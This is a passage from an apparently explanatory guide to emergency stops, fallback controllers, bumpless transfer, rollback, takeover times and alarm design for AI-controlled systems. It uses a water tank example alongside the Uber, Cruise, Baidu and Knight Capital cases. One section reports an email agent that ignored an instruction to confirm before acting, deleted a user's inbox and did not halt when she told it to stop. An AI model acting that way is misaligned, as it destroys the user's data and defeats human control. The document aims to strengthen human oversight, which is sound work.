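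A similar stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out.

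凤凰网科技's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. This is plausible, and one passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. However, Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

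If the column is right, a single lost connection made a safety rule a hazard across the city. In San Francisco, the common cause was the power cut, and there were not enough remote staff to help all the cars. A designer who only checks what happens when one car stops will miss both problems. The check has to assume that every car stops at once with no outside help, and each car needs enough equipment on board to leave the traffic lane by itself.

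### Handing control to the fallback

Even a reliable fallback can cause problems when it takes over. Handing over to the level switch is easy because it has no memory, so the brake only has to ramp the pumps from their current setting to the one the switch selects. A fallback that adjusts the flow continuously would be gentler on the pumps, but it usually stores past errors, and that stored value can be badly wrong after hours on standby.

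Suppose the fallback aims to keep the tank at 900 m³ and sets the inflow, in m³ an hour, by the rule

> inflow = 2 × (900 − V) + M

where *V* is the volume and *M* is a running correction. Each hour, *M* grows by the number of cubic metres the tank is below 900, or shrinks by the number it is above. This lets the controller find the right inflow without measuring demand. If the town draws 500 m³ an hour, *M* settles at 500.

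Now suppose the AI has deliberately held the tank at 800 m³ for eight hours while the trusted fallback controller ran in the background. The fallback has had no control over the pumps, but its correction has grown by 100 an hour to 1,300. When the brake trips, the fallback calls for 1,500 m³ an hour, and the pumps go to their maximum of 1,100. The correction takes so long to unwind that the tank rises to just short of the 1,200 m³ at which it overflows.

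The remedy, which engineers call bumpless transfer, is to keep resetting the correction during standby so that the fallback's output always equals the actual pump flow. If the tank holds 800 m³ and the pumps are moving 500 m³ an hour, the first part of the formula gives 200, so the fallback sets *M* to 300. It then takes over at 500 m³ an hour and brings the tank up to 900 m³ over several hours without overshooting.

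The changeover must also leave exactly one controller in charge. Commands the AI sent before the trip may still be travelling across the network, and a late one could reverse the brake's action, so the switch at the pumps must reject them when they arrive.

### Half-finished actions

A brake can interrupt the AI between two steps that only make sense together. Suppose the AI is switching from one pump to another for maintenance, and each pump delivers 550 m³ an hour. It starts the second pump before stopping the first so that the flow doesn't drop. If the brake trips in between, both pumps keep running and deliver 1,100 m³ an hour. The fallback therefore has to check which pumps are running, because it can no longer infer this from the AI's plan.

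Software agents are harder to interrupt safely because they often carry out long sequences of dependent steps. For example, an agent might move 10,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and deleting the original. Stopping it after 6,000 records would leave the records split between the two databases, which could keep both from working properly.

The standard protection against this in databases is the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database keeps enough information to undo the changes and restore the earlier values, which is called a rollback. If the agent moves the records in batches of 100, with each batch as one transaction, a stop leaves at most one batch to undo. The records are still split, but only between complete batches, and a person can decide whether to finish the move or reverse it.

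Rollback can undo only the changes inside the system that recorded them. If the agent also emailed each customer, restoring the database doesn't unsend the emails. The company can only compensate by sending a correction, just as it can refund a payment. Some actions, such as publishing a password or releasing water into a street, have no adequate compensation. An agent should have to pass its strictest checks before taking those actions, since stopping it afterwards does little good.

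Restoring a backup can erase legitimate work done since it was made. So the brake should first freeze the agent's access, keep a record of what the agent did, and leave any large rollback to someone who can see what else would be lost. The agent should not control the rollback, because its account of its own actions may be unreliable. If a short step is safer to finish than to abandon, the brake can let it finish, provided the designer has included its duration in the time budget.

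Many organisations lack a dependable stop, let alone a rollback. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, run by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

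### Restarting on purpose

After the brake trips, the symptom that triggered it often disappears because the fallback is working, but the fault may remain. If the AI regained control as soon as the volume in the tank fell below 1,100 m³, it would do so about three minutes after the volume peaked and might send the same command again.

Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate command to start the machine. This protects a mechanic who has a hand in the machine, and a separate restart command also suits an AI controller. Before giving it, someone should establish why the brake tripped, or at least decide what limits would make another attempt acceptable. The AI also needs fresh readings, because its data on the tank dates from before the trip. It should then take over at the current pump flow, and perhaps be restricted to 300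 to 700 m³ an hour for the first few days.

Baidu's return to Wuhan had some of these features. FintecDaily reports that the cars reappeared in August, four months after the stoppage, in outlying districts with simpler traffic. Restarting in a limited area is sensible, but without a published cause, outsiders can't judge whether the company has fixed the fault.

Cruise lost the power to decide for itself when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the accident. The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the second movement. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the accident. Staff intended to reveal it by playing a video, without mentioning it themselves, but connection problems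 probably stopped officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. The people who authorise a restart need an explicit account of what the system did after the brake acted, as well as before.

### When the AI disappears

An operator can also suddenly lose an AI that it wants to keep using. Many companies use the internet to access hosted models, which run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can withdraw a model from all its customers at once.

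On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer to comply. Its other models remained available. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed that this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

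This was a very broad stop in the sense used by Feldgoise and colleagues. The order covered foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no means of separating US users from others, according to a legal article on Mondaq. A supplier can narrow a stop only with controls it has already built. A customer whose pumps depended on either model would have lost its controller without any sign of a fault in its own system.

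The contract is unlikely to help a customer whose AI service is suspended. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow the company to suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude its liability for the consequences. The article recommends having a plan to switch to another supplier, older technology or manual work. It also suggests using older models where they are good enough, on the grounds that governments are more likely to disable the newest and most powerful ones.

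For the tank, a timer can enforce the two-minute limit on commands. Every valid command resets it, and if it runs out, the brake disengages the AI and gives control of the pumps to the level switch. The timer works the same way whether the commands stop because of a broken cable, an unpaid bill or a crash at the data centre, so the waterworks doesn't need to know the cause. The timer must run on equipment at the waterworks, since one in the cloud could become unreachable along with the AI.

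The fallback may then have to last for weeks. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an agent to register new clients. The firm could tolerate a gap of a few days but not of months. A town can't tolerate a gap of even two hours in its water supply. People can run the pumps by hand in the meantime only if they still know how, which is doubtful after years of automation, whereas the level switch needs no practice.

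The system should not switch automatically to another model, even if the supplier's other models still work. The replacement has never controlled this tank and may respond differently to the same instructions. If it comes from the same supplier, the next order or outage could make it unavailable too. The level switch should run the pumps while engineers test the replacement against the written constraints, and the new model should take over only when someone deliberately restarts AI control.

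## Whether a person can take over in time

Unlike restarting the AI, an emergency takeover can't wait until someone is ready. If the waterworks relies on a person to stop the AI, that person has to do so before the tank overflows, and they may be doing something else when the alarm sounds.

Earlier examples allowed 12 minutes for a person to respond. With invented but plausible figures, that time divides up as follows:

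| Stage | What the operator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alarm and gets to the screen | 3 min |
| Understanding | Works out why the tank is filling | 6 min |
| Deciding | Chooses between disengaging the AI, stopping one pump and waiting | 2 min |
| Acting | Finds and operates the control | 1 min |
| Stabilising | Watches the flow come down and checks that the level settles | 3 min or more, after the 12 |

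An operator can finish the first four stages quickly and still do harm in the last. For example, cutting the power to the pumps is fast, but the sudden stop could burst the pipe.

### Watching a reliable machine

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes a takeover harder. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Operators also lose practice, although they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training.

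In the earlier example, the tank's AI fails twice a year, so an operator on duty for a fifth of the year would face a real failure about once every two and a half years.

Experiments have found problems at each stage. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested noticing in a flight simulation. Volunteers did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Volunteers caught failures well when the gauges were their only task. An operator who also answers the phone and fills in reports is therefore a weaker monitor than one who only watches the tank, but few companies would pay for an operator with no other duties.

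Understanding depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing, what that implies and where it is heading. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept some control stayed more aware. Someone who has adjusted the tank's inflow all morning already knows that 1,100 m³ an hour is too much, while someone who has only watched has to work it out.

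People also tend to trust the machine over other evidence, which is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to point out, while people without an aid missed 3% using the same instruments. *SoK* describes how this could happen on a power grid, where an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action and a tired operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

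Two newer studies looked at professionals working with AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. These doctors were experienced and still did the examinations themselves, whereas a waterworks operator may not touch the pumps for months and so could lose more skill.

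### Measured takeover times

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was counted from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

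Much of that range comes from the situation. By comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each one changed the average time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
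| Receiving a warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

The rows marked with an asterisk rest on five studies or fewer.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, often because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow response is not always a bad one. Some of the studies found that people responding under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. Many experiments also tested each person repeatedly. Because people do better on a second attempt, the results may overstate how well a real operator would handle a first emergency, which may be the only one they face.

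In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control in non-emergency conditions, while either watching the system or reading a newspaper. They took longer when reading, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, covering about 60 to 800 metres in that time. The researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average, and warned that too little notice could make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

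The averages also exclude any driver who never responded, and nearly all of the tests took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say that their results cannot show how much time is safe.

### What the slowest people do to the tank's budget

Suppose the 12 minutes for the tank is the average time an operator needs to act. If the pumps stick at full flow, the operator has to act by minute 28 to leave time for the pumps to slow down. The level alarm sounds at minute 15, which leaves 13 minutes, one more than the average operator needs.

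Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In the 14 driving studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median. A log-normal curve, which has this kind of tail, can be fitted to that ratio. If operators' times have the same shape and a mean of 12 minutes, half of them respond within 10.7 minutes, but the rest are spread widely:

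| Alarm | Sounds at | Time left for the operator | Takeovers that are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level above 1,050 m³ | 15 min | 13 min | 34% |
| Pump flow doesn't match the command | 3 min | 25 min | 4% |

A designer who compared the 13 minutes available with the average takeover time would approve a brake that fails one time in three. The earlier alarm cuts the failure rate to about one in 26. The operator would need 33 minutes to complete 99% of takeovers in time, but the tank overflows sooner than that, so no alarm can make a person that reliable against this fault.

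These percentages show the effect of the spread and are not a forecast for any real waterworks. A trained crew always in the control room may vary less than drivers, while a single engineer on call at home may vary far more. The company can measure how much its own staff vary by running unannounced drills on ordinary shifts, including at night, and recording every response. It should count people who never respond as failures instead of leaving them out.

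### The Uber crash in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a design depends on a person in its most urgent moments. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

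| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object that is partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
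| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Detection took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the SUV's path.

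The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert her when the delay began.

Requiring three bad readings before the tank's alarm sounds serves the same purpose as Uber's delay, but it takes two of the 30 minutes available. Uber's delay took five-sixths of the remaining time. Based on the NTSB's speed data, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began and less than four metres away when it ended. Police found that the SUV, once braking fully, could stop from 43 mph in roughly 21 metres on that road. Brakes need a moment to build up force, so immediate full braking might not have avoided the collision, but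 the SUV would have been moving much more slowly when it hit her.

Uber's software was not allowed to brake that hard. If the braking it was allowed could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, leaving harder braking to the operator. The Volvo's own emergency braking could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, but Uber had disabled it whenever its software was driving. The NTSB concluded that disabling it removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

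The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

This is a fair judgement of the operator, but a designer has to expect distraction like hers. The NTSB called it a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake. It had a camera pointing at them but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut back from two operators to one.

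About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg and the operator had reacted as quickly, she would have taken control with the SUV still about 50 metres away, more than twice its stopping distance. The software's data did not yet indicate a collision, so a system sensitive enough to alert at that point would give many false alerts. But a false alert does far less harm than needless hard braking, so alerts can have a lower threshold than braking.

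After the crash, Uber re-enabled the Volvo's braking, let its own software brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could only reduce the impact, and put a second operator back in the car. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's assessment of its own software is right, the car could have avoided the crash without the operator's help.

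### Two rules for an operator who may not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) deals with the same problem in cars that people can buy. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exclude systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

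When the car needs the driver, it handles the takeover in steps:

1. It shows a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, and turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down.
3. Within four seconds, it makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if it hasn't already.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, it begins to bring itself to a stop. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

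At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum under the regulation for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to respond, by which time the car would have stopped, although the stronger warning might have prompted a faster response. Ten seconds will be too short for some drivers, but the car will stop even if they don't respond.

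The car also checks that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if they don't respond within 15 seconds, it prompts them to take over. It also prompts them to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. If it stops because nobody took over, it may not move again without manual input, a restriction that Cruise's car needed.

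Nuclear plants are designed to stay safe at first without help from operators, although operators may act early. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that a safety analysis must allow for operators to diagnose an accident and act. If the plant would come to harm sooner, the protection has to be automatic. Regulators in different countries have used round figures of between 10 and 30 minutes for this minimum.

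NUREG-1852, a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers actions that staff take by hand after a fire. A nuclear plant has to demonstrate that its crews can complete each action in the time available, with a margin for conditions that a drill can't fully reproduce, such as smoke.

Applying such a rule to the stuck pumps shows how much depends on the figure chosen. Here the period starts at the alarm, and the operator still has to act by minute 28:

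| Time with no operator action counted | Left after the level alarm at 15 min | Left after the mismatch alarm at 3 min |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | None | None |

The UN regulation gives the driver the first chance to act because the car can keep driving safely in the meantime. An accident at a nuclear plant may not leave time for a person to respond, so automatic equipment acts first and people take over later. A waterworks can use either approach, depending on the fault. When the AI's commands stop arriving, the nuclear approach fits because the level switch already takes over without waiting for anyone. If the AI signals for help while the tank is well within its limits, the AI can keep running the pumps for a while, provided that the level switch takes over if nobody answers.

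### Which time budgets allow a human brake

A person can serve as the brake only if the time left after the alarm is longer than the slowest credible takeover plus the time the process needs to settle. No design can meet that condition in a car with a pedestrian a second or two ahead. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) put balancing power grids within milliseconds in the same category, and would let machines do it within fixed safety limits and without routine human involvement. Their scheme is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the time limits alone are enough to establish this point.

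An alert person can often take over within ten seconds to a minute, but measured takeover times vary too much to rely on this. The automatic response should be ready to act whether or not anyone responds, as in the UN regulation. Several minutes to half an hour seems ample and is probably the easiest interval to misjudge. The stuck pumps leave an operator about this long, so the tank still needs its automatic trip at 1,100 m³.

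People are a reasonable first line of defence when they have hours to respond, as they do when the inflow is only slightly too high. After the cumulative alarm sounds, the tank takes another three hours to reach 1,100 m³. The automatic trip should still stay in place, because a person who has gone home or fallen asleep may not respond within three hours.

Sharma and Pursiainen also distinguish between a person who can override the AI and one who must approve an action before it happens. If the process is safe while it waits, requiring approval means the person doesn't have to step in quickly to prevent harm. The tank's AI could need permission to raise the inflow above 700 m³ an hour, with inflow matching demand until someone answers. A slow response would then delay a refill rather than cause a flood. But the delay could matter during a fire, and an operator who has approved hundreds of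 sensible requests may approve a bad one without much thought.

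## Designing alarms, displays and the stop control

In the takeover example, the operator spends half of the 12 minutes working out why the tank is filling. A clearer screen could shorten this step, and a confusing stop control could delay the rest of the takeover. Microsoft's third requirement, "best practice in human-computer interaction design", covers both the screen and the control but is too general to test a product against. Other industries have more specific rules. Machine builders have a standard for emergency stops, process plants limit how many alarms an operator should receive, and aviation regulators specify what information a cockpit warning must give the pilot.

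### What a stop control has to do

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. As iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises it, a single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, adapted a similar list for AI from ISO 10218-1, a standard for industrial robots. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI that could injure people or cause very large financial losses. The stop function must:

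- have priority over all the application's other functions;
- shut down every threat from the parts the application controls;
- give people a way to control threats arising from the application;
- stay active until someone resets it;
- reset only after explicit confirmation.

Constant availability and the single action are missing from this list, so a designer needs ISO 13850 as well. Most of the combined requirements translate into simple tests for the tank:

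| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | The emergency may come when the network is down or the AI is busy | Press stop with the network cable unplugged |
| One action | A frightened person may forget a second step or mistype a password | Ask a new employee to stop the AI without logging in |
| Priority | The AI may be sending commands at the same moment | Have the AI send commands continuously, and check that none reaches the pumps after the press |
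| Stays on | The fault may still be there when the person lets go | Restart every computer, and check that the AI still has no control |
| Explicit reset | Someone may release the button without knowing why a colleague pressed it | Reset the button, and check that the level switch keeps running the pumps |

The standard's second edition, ISO (2006), made mechanical latching compulsory, meaning the button physically stays in after someone presses it. A button on a screen can't do this, and its software may not preserve the stop command when the computer restarts. The waterworks should therefore have a physical button wired to the switch that disconnects the AI from the pumps.

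The designer must also decide how much each button stops, which ISO 13850 calls its span of control. If the tank's AI also sets the chlorine dose, a button that disconnects it only from the pumps leaves it able to overdose the water. But a single button that disconnects the AI from all the towns it serves would also remove it from towns where it is working well.

The tank's stop button should transfer control of the pumps to the level switch and leave their power on. The tank would still need the automatic trip even if the button worked perfectly. Leuze, an equipment maker, ranks emergency stops below automatic protection because a person has to trigger them.

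### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, reported that she couldn't use her phone to stop OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages in which she ordered the agent to stop. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, so the case rests mainly on her account and screenshots.

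Yue called it a rookie mistake. The agent had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, but her real one was much larger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job condenses the earlier part of its conversation. TechCrunch suggests that her instruction may have been lost in this step. A rule that exists only in the conversation is a poor safeguard because the AI can lose or ignore it. A separate program that held every deletion until she approved it would not have had this weakness.

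Her stop messages had a different problem. She had tried "do not do that" and some longer messages containing "stop", but never the word by itself. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a reply telling her that "stop" alone would have aborted the task, and that she could have repeated it if several tasks were queued.

This control did not meet ISO 13850's single-action requirement, because a user might have to send the right word several times. She also had no stop that worked from where she was. OpenClaw's developers soon added more stop phrases. According to the release notes for a test version (OpenClaw, 2026), these include "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and equivalents in other languages, with or without punctuation at the end.

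This is an improvement, but the phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" might not work. People in an emergency shouldn't have to work out the exact wording. A button that withdrew the agent's access at the email provider would work regardless of what the user typed or how the agent interpreted it.

### Accidental presses and who may press

A stop that anyone can trigger with one action is also easy to trigger by mistake. Software usually guards against this with a confirmation box, which adds a second action and delays intentional stops. A raised collar around a physical button protects it from accidental bumps without adding a step. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, says people should be able to operate them without hesitation, and ISO 13850 requires the part they press to be red.

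Making a mistaken press cheap is better still. Suppose a needless stop at the waterworks costs £20, because the level switch uses more expensive electricity for a few hours, and an overflow costs £50,000. If pressing stop would prevent the overflow, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 2,500, so an operator with even a mild suspicion should press.

The switch that cuts power to the pumps should have a cover, look different from the AI's stop button and be some distance from it, because an accidental press could burst the pipe.

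Poretschkin and colleagues require a detailed, risk-based justification for any limit on who may use the stop. They also want users to know that stopping can itself be dangerous. At the waterworks, there is little reason to limit who may press the physical button. A cleaner who sees the tank overflowing should be able to press it. A remote stop needs a login, because otherwise an attacker could keep the AI out of action. The main restriction should be on restarting the AI, which can wait for someone who understands the fault.

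### Alarms that call for an action

Operators won't press anything until they notice a problem. The best-known guide to alarms in process plants is EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American standard is ISA-18.2. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* combines their definitions of an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A sound that requires no action therefore shouldn't be an alarm.

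EEMUA 191 bases its limits on how much information an operator can process. ABB, which makes control systems, lists these limits as an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. About 5% of alarms should have high priority and 15% medium. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 both say an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. IChemE defines an alarm flood as a rate above what the operator can handle, such as ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

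Many plants have gone far beyond these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares them with typical rates in several industries:

| | EEMUA limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

At the peak rate for power plants, an alarm sounds every 1.7 seconds, too fast for anyone to work out what each one means. But the limits are achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that about a third met the limit for normal operation. Roughly another quarter had one or two alarms every ten minutes, which EEMUA calls manageable. Both sets of figures are old, and plants may have improved since.

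Alarms can be infrequent and still not be useful. The tank monitor that raised 526 false alarms a year for two real failures stayed at about a hundredth of EEMUA's limit. An operator watching 100 such tanks would receive 144 alarms a day, which is the limit, and could reasonably ignore nearly all of them.

Requiring an operator action for every alarm removes more of the useless ones. For each alarm, the designer writes down what the operator should do and how soon. An alarm for a mismatch between command and pump flow easily meets this requirement, because the operator can press stop if there is no obvious explanation.

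The level alarm at 1,050 m³ fails because it also sounds during ordinary refills, when no action is needed. Ending planned refills at 1,000 m³ would fix this by keeping the volume below 1,050 m³ even while the pumps slow down. The town would lose 100 m³ of storage, about 12 minutes' supply, but every level alarm would then mean that something is wrong. Silencing the alarm whenever the AI has scheduled a refill would be less safe, because a faulty AI could silence its own alarm by scheduling one.

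An alert for unfamiliar conditions is harder to fit to the rule because "have a look" is a vague instruction. For the tank, the instruction could be to compare the inflow with the town's demand and press stop if the inflow is too low. That check would catch the festival fault. If the designer can't think of a useful action, the message can appear on the screen without a sound.

One failure can also set off many alarms at once. Suppose the same operator watches 12 tanks and the AI's supplier goes offline. All 12 timers run out within two minutes and set off 12 alarms, which is already a flood. A single alarm could show that the AI is offline, list the tanks and prompt the operator to check that every level switch has taken over.

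### Ninety-seven unread warnings

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, received warnings more than an hour before an expensive failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, describes the failure. The firm had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its trading orders to the market. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders without checking how many had already gone through. The software did not involve AI.

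From 212 customer orders, the faulty server produced more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. One alarm, with an instruction to keep the router off the market until staff had checked the servers, would have been enough. An alarm for each email would have been a poor remedy, because 97 alarms spread evenly over that period would come to about 11 every ten minutes, just over the threshold for an alarm flood.

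After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But the account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's $2 million limit, so a viewer had to know it already. The screen also raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

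The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Disconnecting the router first and investigating afterwards would have been far cheaper, even if the suspicion had turned out to be wrong. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Without such guidance, an employee who stops a system has to defend the decision alone. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, so anyone who disconnected its router needlessly would have had a lot to explain. The SEC didn't say in its order that fear of blame held anyone back, but the problem is predictable, because everyone knows who ordered a needless stop, while an overflow can be blamed on the machine. An operator who expects a reprimand for every needless stop will wait for much stronger evidence than a 1 in 2,500 chance.

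The waterworks can deal with this by writing down in advance when operators must press stop. A suitable rule could be that if the pump flow differs from the AI's command and the operator can't explain why within a minute, they must press stop and investigate afterwards. Managers should promise not to discipline anyone for following the rule, and should review late stops at least as carefully as needless ones.

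### What the operator must see at once

A person deciding whether to press stop needs to know who is in control, what the AI is trying to do, what the brake has done and how much time is left. If the pumps are stuck at full flow, the tank's screen could answer these questions three minutes into the fault, when the tank holds 930 m³:

| Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Who is in control? | The AI |
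| What is the AI trying to do? | Hold the tank at 900 m³. Command: 500 m³/h. Actual flow: 1,100 m³/h |
| What has the brake done? | Nothing yet. The level switch will take over at 1,100 m³, in 17 minutes |
| How much time is left? | Overflow in 27 minutes. Press stop within 25 minutes |

After the brake trips, the most important thing for the display to show is whether the AI is still in control. An operator who thinks it is may give it new instructions and wait for a response from pumps that it no longer controls.

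For the second, the screen should read the command from the equipment at the pumps and show it beside the measured flow. An AI that can write could also explain its plan, which might help, but the explanation could be wrong for the same reason as the command.

The countdown spares the operator arithmetic under pressure and shows the limit on the screen, which Knight's monitor did not do. But it is accurate only if the level sensor is. If the sensor sticks at 600 m³ while the tank really holds 900, the screen will show an hour until overflow when only 30 minutes remain, and the countdown will stay at an hour. Once the monitor detects that the reading isn't changing as it should, the screen should replace the countdown with an instruction to press stop.

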